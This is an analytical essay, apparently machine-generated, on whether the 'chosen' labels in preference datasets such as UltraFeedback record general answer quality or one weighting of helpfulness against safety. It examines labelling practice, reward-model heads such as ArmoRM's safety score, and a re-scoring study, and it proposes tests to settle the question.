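# Whether "chosen" labels in preference datasets measure general quality or one particular value judgement

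## What does a "chosen" label record?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts for a language model, each with two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A prompt with its two labelled answers is a preference pair. Developers train models on these pairs after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. They do this because a model that has only been pre-trained will reproduce the falsehoods and abuse in its corpus. They use comparisons because nobody can write a rule for a good answer that covers every request, and it is much easier to pick the better of two answers.

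The labeller is the person or AI model that chooses between answers. It is disputed what that choice records. It may measure how good an answer is by any standard a reasonable person would hold, or it may record one way of settling a conflict between values, such as helpfulness and safety, that another reasonable person would have settled differently. A developer who takes the label for a measurement will treat disagreement between labellers as error and average it away. If the label settles a conflict of values, a developer who does this is taking a side without saying so.

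### From a verdict to a trained model

The best-known way to train on preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, labellers rank a model's answers by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. Second, where several labellers ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, perhaps by majority. Third, the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score meant to predict which answers labellers prefer. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with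 a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

A "chosen" label records very little of the labeller's thinking. A typical dataset holds the prompt, the two answers and the verdict, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out. The label is the same whether the labeller rejected the other answer because it was false, because it was rude, or because they wanted to finish the batch.

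Many labellers are crowdworkers. Others are users comparing two replies to their own question, specialists hired for medical or legal answers, or AI models, which cost much less. Developers also give labellers very different instructions. In a passage that Coyne quotes, OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They were less likely to hire applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers, who collected pairs for a helpful and harmless assistant the same year, mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit" and did not filter the workers by agreement.

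An AI judge's brief is a written prompt. GPT-4, for instance, scored the answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset that supplied 64,000 pairs for *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024). In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges answers against written principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes an Anthropic statement that the model works from one principle at a time. The paper describes the selection as random. When two principles favour different answers, the winner then depends on which principle was selected.

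### Three readings of the label

The shared-quality reading treats labels as noisy measurements of a single ordering of answers that reasonable judges share. This is the default in technical writing. Liu and colleagues, for example, describe the chosen answer as the one that "has better quality". *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* states the underlying assumption that, for any prompt, one answer has a fixed probability of beating the other under an idealised process of judgement. Each label is then a noisy sample of that probability, and the average approaches it as the number of labels grows. This reading is sensible for a question about the dose of a common drug, because labellers who pick the wrong dose have made a mistake that more labellers, or better ones, will correct.

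The value-resolution reading starts from requests where good principles conflict. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a health question with two candidate answers: "Take an aspirin", which fits the principle of being helpful, and "See a doctor", which fits the principle of referring people to experts. A labeller who picks one has ranked the principles for that case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) similarly describes a labeller who interprets the request, maps it onto principles such as "avoid harm" that contain no instructions for borderline cases, decides which takes priority, and only then selects an answer. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish this kind of variation, in which labellers weigh accuracy, brevity and empathy differently, from errors such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong box.

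On both readings, the labeller had a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Their doubt is the measurement-failure reading, on which some labels record only inattention, guesswork or the form of the question. Survey researchers have known for sixty years that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and that they often form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording makes salient. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one participant scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one participant gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

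These cases are extreme, but inconsistent ratings are fairly common. When a PRISM participant rated two near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points about 20% of the time. In PluriHarms, scores differed by more than 30 points in about 17% of comparisons between rewordings with the same meaning. The errors did not cancel out, since the less consistent half of the PluriHarms participants rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. However, a chosen label records a comparison rather than a rating, and somebody who scores a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next may well prefer it to an insult on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences, so their evidence mainly concerns judgements of harm, neutrality or tone.

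The readings lead to different expectations about what happens when somebody judges the same pair again.

| Who judges again | Shared quality | Value resolution | Measurement failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same labeller, later | Same verdict, except on near-ties | Same verdict, as long as the labeller's priorities hold | Verdict shifts, even on trivial content |
| A second careful judge | Agreement rises with care and skill | Disagreement persists where values conflict, and only there | Little agreement, unless both follow the same surface cue |
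| The makers of another dataset | Same ordering, perhaps with more or fewer errors | Ordering changes with the priorities in the instructions | Ordering changes with wording, layout and order of presentation |
| A different group of labellers | Little difference between equally competent groups | Differences in a direction that fits each group's values | Differences unrelated to the groups' values |

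Agreement between labellers is a weaker test of the two readings than it looks. If a developer selects labellers who agree with the research team, agreement will be high whichever reading is true, and Coyne notes that labellers may be converging on the designers' own standard. Labellers can also share biases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two familiar ones, which are that labellers tend to find longer answers more helpful and to prefer a fluent wrong answer. Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, because when instructions are vague, some labellers guess at company policy while others follow their own conscience. Xu and colleagues observe that the major public datasets hold either one labeller's verdict or a single merged verdict for each pair, so they can't be used to study disagreement.

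One kind of disagreement is hard to assign to either reading. "Helpful" may mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the question that better wording would fix. A defender of the value-resolution reading could say that the labellers hold three different views of what help is. Repeating the question would not settle this, because each labeller would answer consistently from one day to the next. One would have to ask the labellers what they had meant.

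### One pair, two weightings

A small calculation shows how careful labellers can agree about everything in a pair except the winner. Suppose they score answers from 1 to 5 on two criteria. Answer A gets 5 for helpfulness and 2 for caution, and answer B gets 3 and 5. A labeller who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and caution a weight of 0.3 arrives at these totals:

- A: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1
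- B: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6

That labeller chooses A. A labeller who uses weights of 0.4 and 0.6 gets totals of 3.2 for A and 4.2 for B, and chooses B. Neither has misread the answers. This is a conflict pair, meaning that each answer is better on some criterion, so the choice depends on the weights.

The totals tie at 3.8 when helpfulness has a weight of 0.6. A label for A therefore shows only that this labeller gave helpfulness a weight above 0.6. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) makes the general point that different criteria can rank the same answers differently, and that a binary label discards the information about the trade-off. Labels on many conflict pairs that tie at different weights would narrow down the labeller's weight, provided the labeller used the same weighting throughout.

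If answer C scores 4 on both criteria and answer D scores 3 for helpfulness and 2 for caution, C wins by 4.0 to 2.7 under the 0.7 and 0.3 weighting and by 4.0 to 2.4 under the other. C wins under every positive weighting, so the label gives no information about the labeller's priorities. A dataset of only such pairs would fit the shared-quality reading even if its labellers disagreed strongly about values, because their disagreement would not affect the labels.

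Researchers sometimes write the weighting down as a rule. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) builds a "safe-first" comparison dataset, which uses the helpfulness label if both answers are harmless and the harmlessness label otherwise. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) includes a prompt for an AI judge to score only how well an answer addresses the question, regardless of bias or harm. That judge would choose A. The safe-first rule would choose B if a 2 for caution counts as harmful and A otherwise, so even with a strict priority for safety, someone has to decide which answers count as harmful.

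Most people would agree on some conflict pairs. For example, one answer might score 5 for helpfulness and 1 for caution, and another 4.9 and 5. The cautious answer wins unless helpfulness has a weight above roughly 0.98, which few people would defend. Context can also bring labellers into agreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* remarks that people may want a cautious answer in a safety-critical setting and dislike the same caution in casual conversation, so labellers could still share a weighting for each setting. A pair is open to reasonable dispute when, for that request, some reasonable people's weightings favour one answer and others' favour the other.

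### How many pairs are conflict pairs?

The shared-quality and value-resolution readings can therefore both be true of the same dataset, but for different pairs. The important facts about a given dataset are its share of conflict pairs and how its labellers settled them.

Published estimates of how often helpfulness and harmlessness favour different answers vary widely. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that this happened in 53.8% of pairs in BeaverTails, a collection of safety-related questions. Buyl and colleagues put the share at about 15 to 20% in two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The gap seems odd because the BeaverTails subset that Li and colleagues link to is a 10,000-pair release of PKU-SafeRLHF.

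Much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies count conflicts. Li and colleagues use data in which every criterion must have a winner. Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the two answers on each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and allowed it to return no preference. If one answer is slightly more helpful and the other slightly safer, the pair counts as a conflict under the first method but may well not under the second. When every criterion must have a winner, two unrelated criteria would disagree in half of all pairs by chance. The 53.8% figure is therefore close to what one would expect if helpfulness and harmlessness were independent, and it is weak evidence that they strongly conflict. Conflict is rarer among everyday quality criteria. In HelpSteer, whose labellers scored answers on criteria such as correctness and verbosity, Li and colleagues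 found a conflict rate of 11.9% with three criteria and 17.9% with five.

How often reward models trained for different objectives agree also depends on the task. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measured how often pairs of such models ranked two answers in the same order. The models systematically disagreed on dialogue, while their agreement on summaries was close to the 50% expected by chance.

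A new answer that beats both candidates on every criterion would remove the need to choose between them. Li and colleagues had models try to write such answers. On HelpSteer, the new answers were better on average for both correctness and verbosity. On BeaverTails, they were safer than the originals but somewhat less helpful than the answers labelled as more helpful, so the conflict did not fully disappear, at least with the 7-billion-parameter models used.

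Buyl and colleagues found that when principles conflicted, labellers of the HH-RLHF harmlessness data tended to follow those against cruelty, racism and conspiracy theories and to set aside "be helpful" and "protect free speech", though no principle prevailed every time. One would expect this from labellers asked to look for harm. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate human labels for helpfulness and safety as well as an overall label. The priorities behind the overall label were slightly closer to those behind the helpfulness label than to those behind the safety label, but the difference was not much larger than the statistical error.

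In the same study, when the principles did not conflict and at least one favoured an answer, the human label went against them in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. This result doesn't fit either of the two main readings well. Some of these disagreements may come from labelling mistakes or guesses. Others may come from a consideration missing from the 21 principles, or from a misjudgement by GPT-4o. Unsurprisingly, GPT-4o's own overall verdicts went against its consensus on the principles less than 1% of the time.

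### What labels encode, and whether that is wrong

Coyne separates the question of whether a dataset's labels usually favour caution over helpfulness from the question of whether they should. He distinguishes three kinds of labeller: those who extend the designers' own judgements to new cases, those who supply evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks, and those who have authority to decide because they represent the public. If OpenAI's researchers wanted labels that matched their own preferences and got them, the labels serve their purpose even though they encode one weighting of values. Coyne thinks this is acceptable for a chatbot's tone, which he regards as largely the company's business. He would want labellers who know the subject to supply evidence on the correct dose of a medicine. He would let a representative group decide whether a model should take a stance on who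 won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer.

On this account, a developer can go wrong even if no label is bad, by screening the crowd for agreement with the company and then presenting its verdicts as independent. Finding that reasonable labellers differ does not by itself oblige anyone to preserve the difference. Xu and colleagues trace how language researchers first discarded disagreement as noise and later used it as a signal that improves models, and they argue that it deserves protection as an end in itself. That argument needs a moral premise about pluralism, which counting conflict pairs cannot supply. Coyne proposes labelling separate qualities separately, but somebody must still decide how much each quality counts when they conflict. He asks whether that decision too should rest with the designers, the evidence or a representative body.

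## Do UltraFeedback's labels take a side between helpfulness and safety?

UltraFeedback comes close to what Coyne proposes, because GPT-4 scored each answer on separate qualities before anyone picked a winner. Other researchers then converted the scores into binarized labels, which mark one answer as chosen and another as rejected. The scores are still public, so anyone can compare them with the labels. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, uses the dataset to argue that its labels settle conflicts between helpfulness and safety in one of several reasonable ways.

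### How GPT-4 scored the answers

In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gathered 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and the rest from datasets whose prompts require skills such as following complicated instructions or noticing a false premise. They had four models answer each prompt, drawn at random from a pool of 17 ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker open models, which produced 255,864 answers.

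UltraFeedback also gave each model a randomly drawn principle with each prompt, so that the answers would differ in character. One principle was to use phrases like "I guess" and "probably" when unsure, and another was to end the answer with the model's confidence as a percentage. Some pairs therefore compare a hedged answer with a confident one only because the two models were given different principles.

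GPT-4 then scored the answers in two separate tasks. In one, it read all four answers to a prompt together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness (whether the claims are correct), honesty (whether the answer acknowledges gaps in the model's knowledge) and helpfulness, with a written reason for each rating. In the other, it played a teacher who criticises a single answer and gives it an overall score from 1 to 10. The prompt for this task names the same four considerations.

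Harmlessness is not a criterion in either task. Cui and colleagues write that they did not intentionally add safety-oriented conversations, and they warn that models trained on the data could still behave badly under adversarial prompting. The teacher prompt also includes an instruction that GPT-4's suggestions should not add requirements missing from the user's instructions. GPT-4 may have marked down dangerous answers anyway because of its own training, but nobody specified by how much it should do so.

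In a check on 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, GPT-4 agreed with individual student judges 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with one another (55 to 58%). Ties were allowed, so chance agreement was 33%. These rates don't show how GPT-4 handled the few requests where an answer might do harm.

### From scores to one verdict

To build pairs for DPO, the makers of Zephyr, an open chatbot, took the answer with the highest overall score as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. The resulting dataset has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Liu and colleagues point out that a model trained on it learns from more capable language models and not directly from human feedback.

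GPT-4 gave each answer an overall score separately, and these verdicts come from comparing the two scores afterwards. Cui and colleagues suspect that scoring the answers separately let GPT-4's standards vary between them. They also found that a reward model trained on the overall scores predicted human choices less well on one of four outside datasets than a model trained on the scores for individual criteria.

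Because the rejected answer is picked at random, it is as likely to be the worst of the four as the second best, so many pairs have a wide gap in quality. Two competent judges will agree more often on such pairs than on close ones, whatever their values. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) object in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that binarization hides the size of the gap, because a pair scored 5 and 1 gets the same label as a pair scored 3 and 2.

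Other researchers average the four criteria and ignore the overall score. Cui and colleagues did this for their own main reward model, and *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) uses the same average. The choice can reverse a label. Take an invented row with these scores:

| | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average | Overall score |
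|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer P | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 8 |
| Answer Q | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 | 7 |

The Zephyr rule selects P, and the average selects Q. Averaging at least makes the weights explicit, with a quarter for each criterion and nothing for harmlessness. The overall score depends on whatever weights GPT-4 applied when it scored the response.

A third variant uses a different labeller. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) relabelled the binarized pairs with PairRM, a separate model that ranks answers, so that its old and new data would have the same labeller. A paper that reports training on UltraFeedback may therefore have used any of three sets of labels.

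### Where the criteria disagree

Conflicts between the criteria are common. In *Beyond Single*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the preference on a single criterion openly conflicted with the holistic preference in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples. The models that wrote the answers also had different strengths. Cui and colleagues report that the LLaMA2-Chat models did better on honesty, which they attribute to the models' earlier training on human feedback.

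Zhang and colleagues treat the conflicts as a defect in the data. They estimate how far the other criteria contradict the one that produced a label, then train only on the pairs with the most consensus. They report a relative improvement of over 10% compared with training on the holistic labels. If the labels measure a shared quality, this works because it removes errors. It would also work if the discarded pairs reflected real conflicts between values, since a model can learn more easily from consistent examples. Either way, the gain comes from leaving out the pairs whose interpretation is in dispute.

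In one row of UltraFeedback, a user asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. Cui and colleagues print the four answers with the scores GPT-4 gave them for instruction-following.

| Model | Main advice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | Morning or afternoon | 3 |
| GPT-4 | With a meal containing healthy fats, perhaps in the morning | 4 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | Several options, with a warning that too much can be harmful | 5 |
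| UltraLM-13B | Morning or early afternoon, with a remark that larger doses taken weekly or less often may work better | 5 |

All four answers include advice to consult a professional. GPT-4's reasons for the two lower scores are mostly about missing detail. Its reasons for the two top scores include praise for this advice, so caution received credit even though the criterion's name has nothing to do with caution.

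The two top answers tie on instruction-following, but other criteria would probably separate them. A cautious labeller might prefer the one that warns about excess to the one that recommends larger doses. A strict judge of truthfulness might object to UltraLM's explanation that the body makes more vitamin D from sunlight at those hours, which has no obvious bearing on when to take a pill. Conflicts like these are mild, and most readers would not see them as a clash between helpfulness and safety.

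### The re-scoring study

*Helpful or Safe?* (abstract on the International Conference on Machine Learning website) took 500 random UltraFeedback pairs and counted how often each of three automatic scorers preferred the answer labelled "chosen". Two scorers were general-purpose: Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a reward model not trained on UltraFeedback, and the default score of ArmoRM, a reward model built by Wang and colleagues. The third was ArmoRM's safety score. The ranges below are 95% intervals calculated from the study's percentages.

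| Scorer | Agreement with the label | Pairs out of 500 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 73.0% | 365 | 69–77% |
| ArmoRM, default score | 74.6% | 373 | 71–78% |
| ArmoRM, safety score | 45.2% | 226 | 41–50% |

The study reports that the safety result is below the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.033), meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this far from 50% about one time in thirty. It concludes that scorers that favour helpfulness reproduce the labels but one that favours safety does not, and that this is consistent with a particular trade-off rather than a universal signal of quality. The abstract also mentions four supporting analyses on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, but gives no results from them.

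ArmoRM's default score agreed with the label on 147 more of the 500 pairs than its safety score did, so the two scores must have ranked the answers differently in at least 147 pairs. The model's scores therefore don't all track one quality ordering, but this gap alone doesn't explain why they differ.

None of UltraFeedback's four scores is for safety, so a developer who kept all of them would still have no record of which answer was safer. The abstract attributes the value choice to binarization, which reduces the four scores to one verdict. Binarization does settle conflicts between, say, helpfulness and honesty, but Cui and colleagues settled the one between helpfulness and safety earlier, when they chose what GPT-4 should score. The scoring prompts therefore support the claim that UltraFeedback gives safety little weight, at least in its instructions to GPT-4, better than the 45.2% figure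 does.

Another problem with using a safety score as the alternative judge is that hardly anyone thinks safety is all that matters in an answer. A brevity score would also disagree with most overall verdicts, but nobody would conclude that those verdicts were unreasonable. Supporting the value-resolution reading requires comparing the labels with another reasonable weighting, such as that of a judge who cares about helpfulness but gives safety priority when a request is risky.

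The 73.0% figure fits both readings. If there is one true ordering, and the labels and Skywork each get it right 84% of the time with independent errors, they would agree on about 73% of pairs. Alternatively, many of the 135 pairs on which they disagree may be conflict pairs that Skywork's training data led it to rank differently. One could test this with UltraFeedback's public scores by checking whether those 135 disagreements are concentrated in pairs where the four criteria favor different responses.

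### How much can 45.2% carry?

A random sample of UltraFeedback contains many requests where safety is irrelevant, such as summaries and coding problems. If the safety score is a coin flip on those, they contribute agreement of 50%, and the shortfall has to come from the remaining pairs. Let s be the share of pairs where safety is at issue and a the agreement on them. Then

0.452 = s × a + (1 − s) × 0.5, so a = 0.5 − 0.048 / s.

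The middle column below gives the implied agreement on the relevant pairs, and the outer columns give it at the two ends of the statistical range.

| Share of pairs where safety is at issue | If true overall agreement is 40.8% | If it is 45.2% | If it is 49.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Impossible | 2% | 46% |
| 20% | 4% | 26% | 48% |
| 50% | 32% | 40% | 49% |

An agreement of 2% would mean that the labels almost always favored the less safe answer, which is hard to believe because some unsafe answers are also bad answers, and GPT-4 would have marked them down. At 40%, the labels would lean only mildly away from safety, but half of the dataset would have to raise safety issues, which is unlikely in a collection that did not deliberately add safety conversations. If the share is below 9.6%, no level of agreement on the relevant pairs can produce 45.2%. In that case, either agreement in the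 sample was low by chance, or something other than safety lowered the score's agreement with the labels on ordinary prompts.

Sampling error is a serious possibility. At the upper end of the range, the labels would be almost neutral on safety even if only a tenth of the pairs raised the issue. The p-value is evidence against an exact 50–50 split, but it is very little help in estimating the size of any effect on the pairs that do raise safety.

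### What ArmoRM's scores measure

Two of the three scorers that the study calls independent come from the same network. To build ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues froze an 8-billion-parameter reward model from an earlier paper and fitted a linear layer on top. This layer turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into 19 scores, called heads. Each head predicts the ratings for one criterion in one dataset.

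A second component, the gating layer, then reads the prompt and decides how much each head should count. Its weights are never negative and add up to 1. ArmoRM's default score for an answer is

R = Σ gᵢ × (rᵢ − λᵢ × v),

where rᵢ is the score from head i, gᵢ is the weight that the gating layer gives it for this prompt, v is the score from a head for verbosity, and λᵢ is a penalty that removes the head's correlation with verbosity.

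Five of ArmoRM's 19 heads were trained on UltraFeedback's own ratings, about 240,000 examples in all. One of them predicts the overall score, which decides the label under the Zephyr rule. The gating layer was trained on ten collections of pairs, of which UltraFeedback was the largest, with 340,000 pairs. ArmoRM's 74.6% agreement with the labels is therefore partly agreement with its own training data. Surprisingly, it did hardly better than Skywork, which was not trained on UltraFeedback. Only Skywork's figure is of much use as evidence that an outside judge would reproduce the labels.

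It is also doubtful that ArmoRM's default score favours helpfulness at the expense of safety. Wang and colleagues designed the gating layer so that safety could count heavily for prompts likely to trigger unsafe answers and very little for a maths problem. On the safety section of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the default score picked the right answer 92.2% of the time, compared with 87.2% for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. It still agreed with three-quarters of UltraFeedback's labels. This agreement weakens the claim that the labels depend on a judge that favours helpfulness, but it can't refute the claim because ArmoRM had been exposed to those labels.

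The safety head, by contrast, learned from 30,000 answers in BeaverTails, the collection of safety-related questions discussed earlier, each rated safe or unsafe. As the re-scoring study rightly notes, these ratings did not come from UltraFeedback. But the frozen model beneath the head may well have been trained on UltraFeedback's labels, since Wang and colleagues took both the model and their binarized copy of UltraFeedback from the same earlier paper.

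Training on BeaverTails exposes the head to few ordinary requests. If a user asks for synonyms of "beautiful", neither answer is likely to be unsafe, but the head will still score one higher. A count of agreements gives that trivial difference the same weight as the difference between a refusal and instructions for a weapon. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding helpfulness and harmless tension in reward models*, write that the internal mechanisms behind helpfulness, harmlessness and their conflicts in reward models remain poorly understood. This is a reason not to assume that a head measures what its name suggests on every kind of prompt.

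An informal online audit, *do reward models encode what their labels claim*, found that ArmoRM's "safety" head scored the right answer higher in 85% of RewardBench pairs, including 95% of a set about refusing offensive requests. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human-labelled data, the figure was only 52%. The head also scored the correct solution higher in 81% of maths pairs, where safety plays no part.

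If that last number is right, the safety head follows general quality on ordinary prompts better than chance, which makes the 45.2% result very hard to explain by values. For example, if the head agreed with the labels on 70% of ordinary pairs, at least 35% of the sample would have to raise safety issues, even if the head disagreed with the label on every one of those pairs.

However, the audit may have tested the wrong head. Its list includes "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and a "harmlessness" head separate from "safety". None of these four is among the 19 names in Wang and colleagues' documentation for the released model, where the only safety head is the one from BeaverTails. The audit's "safety" output could be one of the UltraFeedback heads, which would explain why it correlates closely with "honesty" and "truthfulness". So the audit doesn't establish whether the BeaverTails head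 works on everyday prompts.

### Could length explain the result?

Length could make a safety head disagree with the labels even without a conflict of values. In the vitamin D row, GPT-4 gave the shortest answer its lowest score, and its feedback was that the answer needed more detail. A safety head might instead favour short answers, because a short refusal is usually safe and a long answer is more likely to contain something risky. If so, it would disagree with the labels even on questions about grammar.

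The effect would not need to be very large. Suppose the longer answer is chosen in 60% of pairs and the safety head prefers the shorter answer in 74%, with no other connection between the labels and the head's preferences. The, labels and the head would then agree on 45.2% of pairs. If the longer answer were chosen in 70% of pairs, the head would need to prefer the shorter one in only 62% to produce the same agreement. These figures are illustrative, since the abstract does not report answer lengths for its sample.

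ArmoRM's correction for verbosity doesn't remove this worry. According to Wang and colleagues' documentation, ArmoRM applies the correction when it combines the heads into the default score, but leaves the individual head scores, including the safety score, uncorrected.

Length might also have biased the result in the other direction. Wang and colleagues found that most of their heads were strongly correlated with verbosity, so they corrected for it. If the safety head also scores longer answers higher, length would have raised its agreement with the labels, and correcting for length would push the disagreement above 45.2%. Zhang and colleagues dealt with the same problem in their own reward models by balancing the training pairs for length and adding a length penalty. Repeating the re-scoring study on pairs of roughly equal length would show the direction of the bias.

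### A test that would decide

The easiest check uses the 500 pairs the study already has. People who haven't seen the labels or scores would mark the pairs in which at least one answer could plausibly cause harm. If the safety head's agreement is still about 45% on the unmarked pairs, safety doesn't explain the result. If it is close to 50% on those pairs and much lower on the marked ones, the study's interpretation becomes far more credible.

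A random sample of 500 pairs may contain too few marked pairs to measure anything. Searching all 61,100 training pairs for risky requests would be better, and would yield about 600 pairs even if only 1% qualify. One group of people would judge which answer in each pair is more helpful, another group would judge which is safer, and the researchers would keep the pairs where the two judgements differ. About 200 of these, matched for length, would be enough to distinguish 40% agreement from 50% with 80% power.

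This would show whether the labels favour helpfulness, but not whether a reasonable judge could have chosen otherwise. Testing that would require careful labellers with different priorities to pick an overall winner in each pair where helpfulness and safety conflict. If nearly all of them picked the answer that UltraFeedback labels as chosen, the label could still be read as measuring general quality, even in these pairs. If they split according to their priorities, the label would reflect one of several ways to weigh helpfulness against safety.

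A last experiment would test the scoring prompt by having a current model score the same pairs twice, once with UltraFeedback's four criteria and once with harmlessness added as a fifth. If the value-resolution reading is right, the winner should change often in conflict pairs and rarely elsewhere. If the winners barely change, harm was already affecting the judge's scores without being a listed criterion, and its omission matters less than it appears to.

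## How strong is the evidence that labels track a shared notion of quality?

A reward model trained on one group's labels can often predict the choices of people who followed different instructions and judged different kinds of text. This is stronger evidence for a shared notion of quality than a 73% match between one reward model and one dataset. If labels reflected only each group's own priorities, the predictions would be no better than chance.

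### Predicting other people's labels

In an early test, UltraFeedback (Cui and colleagues) trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on GPT-4's scores alone and used it to pick the better response in each pair from four collections of human judgements. The model matched the human choice in 66.7% of pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, 65.1% from WebGPT (a set of answers to questions), 66.8% from a set of summaries and 68.4% from SHP, which draws on Reddit votes.

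An accuracy of two-thirds should be judged against the best a model could do. Cui and colleagues also trained a model on UltraFeedback plus human labels from all of these collections except WebGPT. Its accuracy was 71.0% on HH-RLHF, 74.0% on the summaries and 73.7% on SHP. Training on GPT-4's labels alone had therefore achieved 16.7 of the 21.0 points above chance on HH-RLHF, or about 80%, and 70 to 78% of the points above chance on the other two. Measured against the best possible accuracy, these shares would probably be somewhat lower, since a much larger reward model from Meta reached 80.0% on SHP. On WebGPT, adding the human labels raised accuracy by only 0.1 of a point.

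In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four human-labelled datasets. They tested each version on RewardBench, which measures the percentage of pairs in which a model scores the right answer higher.

| Training labels | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older preference datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 66.5 |
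| Open Assistant | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 66.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 67.7 |

The four models score almost the same on easy chat, so all four groups of labellers taught roughly the same ordering of clearly good and clearly bad answers. On hard chat the scores differ by as much as 26 points, but on the older preference datasets they are level again at about two-thirds, the same as UltraFeedback's labels achieved. Something common to all these datasets seems to predict about two-thirds of the older labels. The remaining third could be noise or priorities specific to the people who made those labels.

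More recent transfer results are less supportive of a shared notion of quality. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model on a dataset's own labels, used it to label further pairs from that dataset, and trained a larger model on those new labels. They then tested both models on datasets that neither had seen. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on HelpSteer3 scored 4.7 points higher than its small teacher on UltraFeedback but 2.6 points lower on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. If all three datasets measured the same quality, one would expect a more capable student to outscore its teacher on both.

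But the training method also matters. That student was already trained with a penalty that Le and colleagues designed to keep a model's internal representations close to their state before the training. With UltraFeedback as the training data, the penalty raised the student's gain on HH-RLHF from 0.6 to 4.4 points. The penalty uses no labels from the new dataset, so it can't have taught the model anyone else's values. At least that part of the transfer failure therefore came from overfitting to UltraFeedback's peculiarities.

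A reward model may also do badly on a new dataset because its training data did not include similar comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes an experiment that fitted simple reward models to 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, including UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts with labels from a single outside judge. A model's performance depended on both the size of the reward differences in its training data and how well that data covered the kinds of comparison in the test. A reward model trained only on safety questions may therefore do badly on cooking questions even if its training labels reflect the same notion of quality as the test labels.

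### What the benchmarks leave out

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) replaced the two-answer format with one right answer among four, which lowers the chance score to 25%. The best model in the paper scored 84.1%. They also ran 17 of their own reward models on several benchmarks, including one built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' replies. Scores on the Arena votes correlated at 0.89 with scores on RewardBench 2, where correctness or compliance with the request decides most items. Reward models that are good at finding right answers therefore also predict well what the public likes.

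However, a correlation across models can be high simply because some of the 17 models are more capable than others. A capable model does better on almost any test, so scores on two tests can correlate even if the tests measure different things.

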